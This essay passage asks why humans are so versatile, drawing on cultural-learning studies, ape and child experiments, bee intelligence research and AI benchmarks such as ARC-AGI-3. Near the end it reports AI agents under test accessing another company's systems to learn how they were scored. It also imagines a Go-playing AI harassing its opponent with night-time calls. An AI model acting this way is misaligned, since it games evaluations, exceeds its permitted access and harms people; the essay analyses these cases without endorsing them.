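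Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a cook who experimented might well stop there, and the resulting poisoning could take years to show. In Henrich's view, people who copied the whole procedure stayed healthier than those who tried to reason about it.

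Explorers provide a rough test of what intelligent people can do without local knowledge. In the late 1840s, all 129 men remaining on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their ships near King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit lived. Robert Burke and William Wills starved in 1861 at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha knew how to live. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

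These cases are less conclusive than they sound. Writers choose them because the explorers died, but other newcomers survived. When Franklin's men abandoned their ships, 105 of them were still alive, far more than the Netsilik would have tried to feed in one place. King's survival doesn't show that he learned much, because his hosts gave him food. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen is a better example of learning from local people. He spent two winters on King William Island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to dress for the cold and travel over snow, which later helped him reach the South Pole.

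The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is closer to an experiment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. They knew such things were possible and badly needed them, but went without for about forty years, until migrants from the Baffin Island area taught them the skills again. Since their brains had not changed, this is strong evidence that a central capacity alone isn't enough to produce a kayak, even when a whole community needs one.

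The three explanations predict different results in experiments.

| Test | Central capacity | Combined specialisms | Cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children against apes | Ahead on most kinds of task | Ahead where humans have a specialism | Ahead mainly at learning from others |
| One person alone with a new problem | Well ahead of an ape | Ahead if known skills can combine | Little better than an ape |
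| A technique that improves over generations | Understanding should help a great deal | Depends on which skills it uses | Copying success can be enough |

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of food under moving cups, and six were about other individuals. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years from starting school. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct responses.

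| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Adding up quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
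| Pointing to the right cup | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues think that children have a special talent for social learning and use it to acquire everything else. They concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence, since that should have put the children ahead by similar amounts in both halves.

But the tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task. Each participant had only one trial of it, yet that trial makes up a quarter of the score for understanding causes. Without it, the children's physical average rises to about 73% and the chimpanzees' falls to 67%. The children were ahead on the other three tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this and suggested that humans may be better at reasoning about hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Such an ability would be much closer to a central capacity.

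Guessing also makes the physical and social halves hard to compare, because participants could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. Suppose one species knows the answer to 60% of trials and another knows 30%, and both guess between two cups the rest of the time. They score 80% and 65%, so a true gap of 30 points looks like 15. Much of the social gap comes from the copying task, and leaving that task out reduces the gap from 38 points to about 20.

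Humans designed and gave the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the apes had grown up with people and were bolder with new objects and strangers than the children. A more serious problem is that the tests may miss large differences between minds. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If monkeys and chimpanzees score almost the same on the physical tasks, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

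The children were also very young, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues, including Herrmann, compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had hardly improved. A central capacity for learning would produce this pattern, because learning takes time, but so would two more years of language and instruction. The children's advantage on social tasks at two is harder to reconcile with a capacity that helps equally with everything.

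### A puzzle box in three stages

If culture explains human versatility, children should do best when they can learn from each other. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for apes and monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

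Fifteen of 35 children aged three and four reached the last of three stages, compared with one of 33 chimpanzees. The children taught each other 23 times, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 stickers. The chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys never taught each other or voluntarily gave food away. All 15 of the most successful children had received teaching or gifts, or had copied what they saw more often than not. Having trained chimpanzees demonstrate all three stages to other groups made little difference.

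Dean and colleagues concluded that the children succeeded because of teaching, imitation and generosity, but they hadn't tested any children alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) tested another 35 children alone with the same box.

| Who tried the box | Time available | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchins in a group (22, then 18 a year later) | 53 hours | 0 |
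| 33 chimpanzees in groups | 30 hours | 1 |
| 35 children in groups | 2.5 hours | 15 |
| 35 children alone | Up to 20 minutes | 9 |

Working in groups helped the children mostly to get started. Nineteen of those who worked alone never got past the first door, compared with eight of those in groups. But the difference between 15 and nine successes at the last stage could easily be due to chance. Reindl and colleagues point out that the box therefore doesn't test for cumulative culture in the stricter sense, which requires children to learn something together that none could discover alone. The two-step box for bumblebees came closer to testing that.

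About a quarter of the children working alone succeeded in 20 minutes without any demonstration, while only 3% of the chimpanzees did in 30 hours. This counts against the strongest version of the cultural explanation, which holds that an individual human is hardly better than an ape at solving new problems.

It doesn't refute that version, because the lone children weren't free of culture. Four-year-olds in England have grown up with doors, buttons and dials. The experimenter also told them that the box held three kinds of sticker, each better than the last, so they knew there was more to find. The experimenter had no way to tell the chimpanzees this. A fairer comparison would use a device unlike anything in a nursery and give the children no more information than the apes.

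Motivation might also matter, since stickers are easier to give away than grapes. In *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner told National Geographic that the results don't rule out cumulative culture in chimpanzees, though if it exists in other species it is "extremely rare". *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument that wild chimpanzees do have some cumulative culture. He compared techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey at different sites and inferred that local groups had added steps to a shared repertoire, though nobody had seen them do so.

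Reluctance to give up a method that works may be one thing that holds chimpanzees back. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box and then saw another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a few switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled chimpanzee switched, and later the majority combined old and new steps. Children switch more readily. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) tested 167 children aged three to five, and most of those who had learned an inefficient method switched to a better one they saw. This flexibility matters for social learning, but it would also help someone working alone, so it fits both the central-capacity and the cultural explanations.

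### A wheel that got faster

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested whether people can improve a technique without understanding it. Participants took turns, in chains of five, adjusting a wheel that had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster down a sloping rail, and could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

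Two factors affect the speed, as CNRS, the French national research centre, explains. The wheel rolls faster if the weights are near the axle, because less of the energy goes into spinning it. For a simple wheel of mass *m* and radius *r* on a slope with angle θ, the acceleration is

$$a = \frac{g \sin\theta}{1 + I/(mr^2)},$$

where *I* measures how far the mass lies from the axle. *I*/(*mr*²) is 0 if all the mass is at the axle and 1 if it is all at the rim. Moving the mass from axle to rim therefore halves the acceleration, and the wheel takes about 41% longer to cover the same distance. The second factor is balance. If the wheel starts with its centre of mass high up, the heavy side falls as the wheel begins to roll and gives it a push. But moving the top weight outwards to get this push also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best setting is a compromise.

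After their attempts, participants saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels improved along the chains, but scores on this test did not improve to match. In a second version, each person also wrote a short theory for the next person, but this had no noticeable effect on progress. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and Derex and colleagues found that inheriting such a theory made people explore less.

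The experiment is good evidence that understanding the whole system isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that people understood nothing. In a later version of the task, each of the four weights could take 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings, and a chain of five people had only 25 attempts between them. Blind trial and error would be unlikely to find one of the best settings that quickly, so people must have noticed some pattern, even if only that pushing the weights inwards helped.

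A group in Lyon led by François Osiurak ran a modified version of the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion, that reasoning about how the wheel works helps people improve it. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels followed similar trends in all three studies, and the fourth person in a chain came close to the fastest possible speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the task measures people's behaviour and reveals little about their thinking. They believe that social learning and causal reasoning evolved together and that this experiment can't separate them.

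The wheel experiment also leaves out the part of human versatility that the honeycomb dam illustrates. The experiment fixes the wheel's parts, purpose and slope, so copying the best setting always works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* objects that someone who copies a technique without understanding it will do well only until the materials run out or the purpose changes, and that adapting it then often requires knowing why it worked. By this argument, culture can explain how people become very good at an old craft, but understanding matters more when they carry its methods into a new one. Laboratory studies suggest that people seldom do this unprompted.

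The simplest kind of cumulative change may need little intelligence. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that passing behaviour from one individual to the next is enough. In that study, baboons reproduced patterns of squares on a screen, and each baboon's attempt became the next one's pattern. Over time the patterns became more regular and easier to reproduce. No baboon had to intend this, because the patterns that were easiest to remember survived the copying.

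### Lost in a rectangular room

Linda Hermer and Spelke ran the best-known experiments on combining specialisms. In 1994 they hid a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room while a toddler watched. They covered the child's eyes, turned the child around several times, and then allowed a search. The shape of the room narrows the choice to two corners, because if the toy's corner has a long wall on its left, so does the diagonally opposite corner.

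Making one of the walls blue removes the ambiguity. Adults used the blue wall to find the correct corner. Toddlers of 18 to 24 months searched the correct corner and its opposite about equally often, as rats had done in similar experiments in the 1980s. The toddlers seemed unable to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall.

In 1999, Hermer, Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested whether adults need language to combine the two. Adults who repeated recorded speech while getting their bearings made the toddlers' mistake, but those who clapped along to a rhythm did not. This looked like direct evidence for Spelke's view that language connects separate systems.

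Later studies considerably weakened the claim that people need language to combine a landmark with the shape of a room. In 2001, Amy Learmonth and colleagues found that toddlers of the same age as those first tested could use a landmark in a room with about four times the floor area. Fish, which have no language, can also learn to use a blue wall. In 2008, Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the adult experiment and found that people could use the wall while repeating speech if they knew the task beforehand or if the room was larger. A spatial task without words disrupted them at least as much as repeating speech did.

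Language may still help without being essential. Jennie Pyers and colleagues tested deaf adults in Nicaragua in 2010. The first generation of signers had developed a new sign language, and the next generation had made its terms for left and right more consistent. The younger signers were better at finding the hidden object. This is good evidence that a shared language improves a skill that doesn't seem to involve language. But the younger signers learned that language from other people, so the result fits the cultural explanation just as well as Spelke's.

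### A general factor in bees

Researchers have looked for a general factor in other animals like the one found in human test scores. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart and colleagues found growing evidence of one in rodents and primates. They also argued that an adult's seemingly separate, specialised ability may come from general learning, much as reading becomes fast and automatic although nobody inherits it. If so, finding a specialised skill in an adult doesn't show that the skill itself evolved.

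Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, claim to have found a general factor in bees. They reanalysed an earlier study in which honeybees learned that one colour meant sugar and another a bitter liquid, then learned the reverse. In a third task, either of two signals alone meant sugar but both together did not. A second group of bees did the same tasks with smells. The samples were small, about 29 bees for colours and 21 for smells.

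Bees that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. For colours, the tasks had correlations of 0.944, 0.562 and 0.445 with the general factor, and the average of the squares gives its share of the variation:

$$\frac{0.944^2 + 0.562^2 + 0.445^2}{3} \approx 0.468.$$

The figure for smells was 52.3%. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite comparable figures of 32.2% for mice, 54.5% for rats and 45.9% for humans.

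Three tasks are too few to test whether there is a single factor. Three positive correlations give three equations for three unknowns, so one factor can almost always reproduce them exactly. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues checked whether the factor was larger than random data would usually produce, and it was, but only narrowly. Hunger or poor health could also make a bee do badly at every task. The researchers similarly suggest that a virus or a harmful mutation might affect all abilities at once in a simple nervous system. They stress that other researchers need to repeat the result.

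Even if this finding holds up, it won't explain why humans are versatile. The general factor accounts for about as much of the variation among bees as among people, who are far more versatile, so its size within a species is evidently a poor guide to that species' breadth. The finding is also consistent with all three explanations, because healthy individuals would tend to do better at everything whether their minds had one central system or fifty separate ones.

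Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and difficult kinds of foraging in 62 species of non-human primate, and corrected for how much scientists had studied each species. In 2011 they reported that a single factor explained about 65% of the variation in these measures. Species that invent more also copy more and use more tools. This is evidence against the view that these abilities are wholly separate specialisms, but it doesn't distinguish a central capacity from culture, since good copiers would pick up more of everything.

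### Old brains and new achievements

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, dates the first behaviourally modern people, with symbols and complicated tools, to around 77,000 years ago. People first landed on the Moon less than 60 years ago. Human skulls became rounder until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so the earliest people's brains may not have been quite like ours. But the ancestors of Europeans and Aboriginal Australians separated at least 50,000 years ago, and children from both populations can learn to read, program computers and fly aircraft. People therefore probably had the mental abilities needed to reach the Moon at least 50,000 years before they did so.

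Supporters of the cultural explanation rightly emphasize that if the brain stayed roughly the same while human achievements multiplied, changes in the brain can't explain the increase.

The opposite comparison holds the culture constant and varies the brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua into their home and for nine months treated her and their ten-month-old son, Donald, alike. Gua was ahead at first on many tests, and learned to use a spoon and follow spoken requests, but she never learned to speak. Donald began to imitate her food calls. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, so this failure is weak evidence about her mind. But later apes that learned signs or symbols also learned far less than an ordinary child does, despite years of teaching, and no other species could have used the knowledge that took people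 to the Moon.

These comparisons don't contradict each other. Suppose the number of domains a creature can master depends on how readily it learns from others, multiplied by how much there is to learn. If human knowledge grows a thousandfold, people can master many more domains, but a species that can absorb almost none of that knowledge stays near zero. Culture would then explain why people today can do more than people of the Stone Age, and inherited abilities would explain why people can do more than chimpanzees. Comparing people with bees and beavers is also a comparison between species, so the timing argument doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's claim that human brains are special, though it is a reason not to use the Moon landing to measure how special they are.

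Henrich thinks that useful techniques and the ability to learn them increased each other. Once a group had techniques such as cooking, individuals who learned them easily had more surviving children, and better learners then accumulated more techniques. This process is hard to start, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and there is little point in being good at learning from others who know very little. He suggests that life on the ground helped our ancestors start it by freeing their hands, making it easier to find tools that others had left, and driving them into larger groups for protection from predators. He admits that this part is speculative.

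Selection for social learning may also have made individuals better at solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar. Sumatran orang-utans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones and were more cautious and less rough with new objects. Forss and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a long evolutionary history of learning from others improves individual learning too. If they are right, a child's ability to open a puzzle box alone may come partly from having ancestors who copied each other. But two species are a small sample, and Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans differ in more than sociability.

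## Tests of machines across domains

People can master more domains now than in the Stone Age because they have more knowledge to learn from. Engineers now train machines on much of that knowledge in written form, which makes it hard to tell a broad machine from a narrow one, though this was easy with the programs that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

### From one game to several

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its programmers had supplied most of its chess knowledge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it a prime example of narrow AI, and note that the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. A self-driving car could make that trip, but it couldn't make a legal chess move if someone held a board in front of its camera.

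AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much more of its skill, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. DeepMind gave a later program, AlphaZero, only the rules, and a single learning method produced superhuman players of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But each game needed its own separately trained network, and the network that had learned chess couldn't play Go.

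AlphaZero's learning method was broader than any of the players it produced, much as natural selection, which produced both the bee and the beaver, is broader than either. The method also needed exact rules so that it could play millions of practice games inside a computer, and nobody can supply such rules for beekeeping.

In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. It could caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its skills were broad, but mostly limited to tasks it had practised.

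### Why language models blur the line

A test of domain generality needs a task that the machine wasn't trained on. Such tasks are rare for a language model, whose training text probably includes beekeeping manuals, handbooks on dams and transcripts of the Apollo missions. The text may well also include Yudkowsky's posts, so a model that proposes a dam with honeycomb inside could be repeating his idea.

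In 2019 Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, to get around this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. People solve a typical puzzle in about 30 seconds. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 systems began to work through problems step by step before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

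*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that training can now produce high scores on both sets without far transfer. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, any new one will resemble something the model has practised, so what looks like far transfer will be near transfer. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

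The foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it thinks doesn't depend on knowledge of a domain. The contrast is too sharp, because people also reason best about what they know well. Physics experts see problems differently from beginners, and most students who knew the story of the general and the fortress didn't think of applying it to the tumour problem. Still, people seem to need far less practice than a language model before they can reason about something new.

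### A checklist of abilities

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence partly by whether a machine must be able to do tasks straight away or learn to do them. Checklists mostly measure what a machine can do straight away.

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, has the most detailed checklist. It defines AGI as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The checklist gives ten points to each of ten abilities and follows a theory of intelligence that psychologists built from human test scores.

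| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are old for the field, and newer models would probably do better on several rows. The zeros for storing memories are still instructive. A person who learns to keep bees this week can build on it next week, but neither model could retain what it learned in one session for use in another. That gap matters more to domain generality than nine points for general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total and still be as impaired as a person with amnesia.

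The equal weights are also hard to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that someone could replace any formula that reduces many abilities to one number with another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Goldfeder and colleagues also think modeling the definition on an educated adult makes it needlessly narrow.

Like the general factor, the theory behind the list comes from differences between people, so it can miss whatever they all share. The list is therefore much better suited to comparing a machine with an educated adult than to comparing species.

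### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test learning more directly. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

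The designers allowed only ideas that people pick up very early, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether games were different enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs put together. This test is one of the few attempts to draw the border between domains by a rule.

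The score depends on how many moves the machine makes compared with a person playing for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{person's moves}}{\text{machine's moves}}\right)^2$$

A machine that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation caps the score slightly above 100% and gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a machine that finishes only the first three at the person's pace scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

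Squaring the ratio penalises brute force. In a trial contest in 2025, the winning program scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the picture and trying many of them. This rule counts only moves in the game, so computation between moves does not lower the score.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game once, in sessions in San Francisco, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The human standard for each level was a player near the middle of those who finished it, so people who never finished didn't count towards it. Many individuals failed games that others solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore about people as a group. It doesn't show that each person can solve every game, just as the Moon landings don't show that each Apollo engineer could have reached the Moon alone.

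The choice of games also favours people. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and kept 135 for the final sets. Each of these had to be solvable by humans, with no such requirement for machines. This is reasonable for a test of whether machines can learn what people can, but such a test can't show whether people or machines are broader overall.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model at ARC-AGI-3's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% after rescoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% in March, when scores were measured against the second-best of ten players. Finishing only the first of five levels at the human player's pace earns 6.7% for a game, so a model could reach 0.50% by doing this in about one game out of 13.

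Scores rose quickly over the next six months.

| Model | Month (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider's adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The last two rows show the same model on the same day in two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes to itself, but the rest of its reasoning disappears after each move. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and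 condense the record when it grows too long.

Keeping Astra's reasoning made more difference to its score than increasing its reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at the maximum setting. The adapter was also faster and used about half as much text on the games that Astra solved in both.

OpenAI had made a similar case in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with these settings. That is nearly five times 7.8%, whereas OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures may come from different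 sets of games. Chollet accepted the settings as fair because they are available to every customer and OpenAI hadn't developed them for this test. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the games.

Work at Duke University supports his distinction. Researchers there built a harness after studying a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The strategy for the first game came partly from the researchers, just as an astronaut survives in a vacuum partly because of the people who made the suit.

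OpenAI's adapter contains no such strategy, so the choice between 62.7% and 99.9% depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The standard score is the right one for comparing models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move.

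In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were and which actions to take next. With a different harness that let it run programs, Astra also built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Building tools this way is much closer to a person learning a craft than to a bee following an inherited habit.

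### What the high scores leave out

The score counts only moves made during the game. Chollet's measure of intelligence also counts what the learner knew beforehand, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra therefore matched people in how much it had to explore each game, but it may not have acquired skills as efficiently as they did.

Astra was also expensive. The adapter run cost about 18,800 dollars for the test's 55 games, or about 342 dollars a game. The foundation paid its human players about 13 dollars for each game they tried, before bonuses. The higher cost doesn't make Astra less general, but at 27 times the price it is a less cost-efficient learner.

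It isn't clear what held back the early models. The foundation thinks the Duke experiment shows that neither the grids nor the way models receive them was the obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states the opposite view in its title. People see a picture of the game, while a model may have to reconstruct it from a long list of numbers. If perception was the main difficulty, the models scored near zero in March more because they lacked a good way to see the game than because their reasoning was limited.

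ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by 20 November 2026 GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The same list gives Astra 99.95%, close to its adapter score, so the list's scores aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Some other recent models did far worse on the games than on the older puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
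| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Inkling 2 Small solved almost all of the original static puzzles and almost none of the games. Different harnesses may explain some of the gap, but a near-perfect score on one test of novelty is evidently a poor guide to performance on another, even when the same organisation designed both. The puzzles seem to have become a domain of their own, and a model can be good at them while its abilities remain narrow.

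The same could eventually be true of the games. The foundation keeps its test games private and made them unlike the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games with the same controls and kind of hidden goal. No one outside the companies can tell how much of the rise came from such training.

Even a clean result in the games would be limited evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world outside them often has neither.

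### Practical tasks

Astra's results are more mixed on practical tasks than on games. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced, although Astra had scored eight times as high as that model on ARC-AGI-3. Astra did better at long projects involving office knowledge but worse at banking support and scientific programming. On the firm's index for coding agents, it was level with two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. How much Astra seems to have improved therefore depends on the choice of tasks, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict for any attempt to reduce many abilities to one number.

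### Winning at Go by telephone

*General intelligence* uses AlphaGo in a thought experiment about what a broader machine would do. AlphaGo plays to win, but it can only choose among legal moves. It could not make a prank call to Lee Sedol's home at night to leave him tired for the next day's game, because it has no way to learn about telephones or sleep.

A general system with the same goal might learn that a human is choosing the opposing moves, that tired humans play worse, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then plan to wake its opponent with phone calls during the night. The plan fails if the system lacks any of this knowledge, since knowing how phones work doesn't help a machine that doesn't know people sleep. This is why breadth can be worth more than the sum of separate skills, and also why it worries people who work on safety.

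A language model could describe this plan today, but that is weak evidence of generality because the entry has been online for years. Machines' actions are better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test went beyond their task and accessed another company's systems, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Like the imagined Go player, the agents acted on the test itself and not just on the problem they had been given, which AlphaGo could not have done. But they stayed within computing, a large part of such agents' training, while the phone call joins three domains that have little in common. The incident is good evidence that machines are no longer confined to the problem they are given, and weaker evidence that they can learn new domains.

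### Whether current AI is general

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They use a common definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They note that we judge other people to be generally intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and argue that we should judge machines the same way. They think current models already do more than we would demand of a person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and records objections from its readers, many of them philosophers.

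They also answer the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do. They say a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but domain generality is an ability to learn, so speed matters, especially where examples are scarce. Before 1969 no one had experience of working on the Moon, so a learner that needed a million examples could not have prepared for it.

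The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test and nobody would call the table intelligent. He is right in principle, but no real table could hold the answers to private games that its makers had never seen, so a table is a much less plausible explanation of success on unfamiliar tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. It reports that other models could predict people's choices in one of these tasks about as well once they were given information about how the task worked. Matching human behaviour is therefore poor evidence of thinking in a human way. This does not undermine the bee and beaver argument, which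 is mainly about how much a creature can learn to do. It is a bigger problem for the further claim that one central capacity explains the breadth, because a machine might reach similar breadth by quite different means.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and his co-authors define generality by what humans can do but then dismiss the need for a body as human-centred bias. This affects the original example, because building hives and dams is physical work. A text-only model's inability to stack mud is no more evidence about its mind than a beaver's lack of wax glands is evidence about the beaver's. If a robot with capable hands still couldn't learn to build, that would be evidence about its mind.

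Chen and his co-authors wouldn't give up their view because of a few strange errors, since people have false memories and see illusions too. But a large class of ordinary mental tasks that most adults can do and the best systems can't would refute it, because their definition requires a system to do "almost all" of what humans do. Learning on the job over months, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, is a plausible candidate.

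Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the question of whether a machine has reached general intelligence is badly put. They expect even very capable systems to make odd mistakes, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, so in their view neither a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 nor a failure at counting can settle how broad a system's abilities are. Their view would be weakened if very different abilities had a strong tendency to rise together from one machine to the next, so that a single number predicted how a system would do on untried tasks. The smaller models that solve the puzzles but fail the games support their view.

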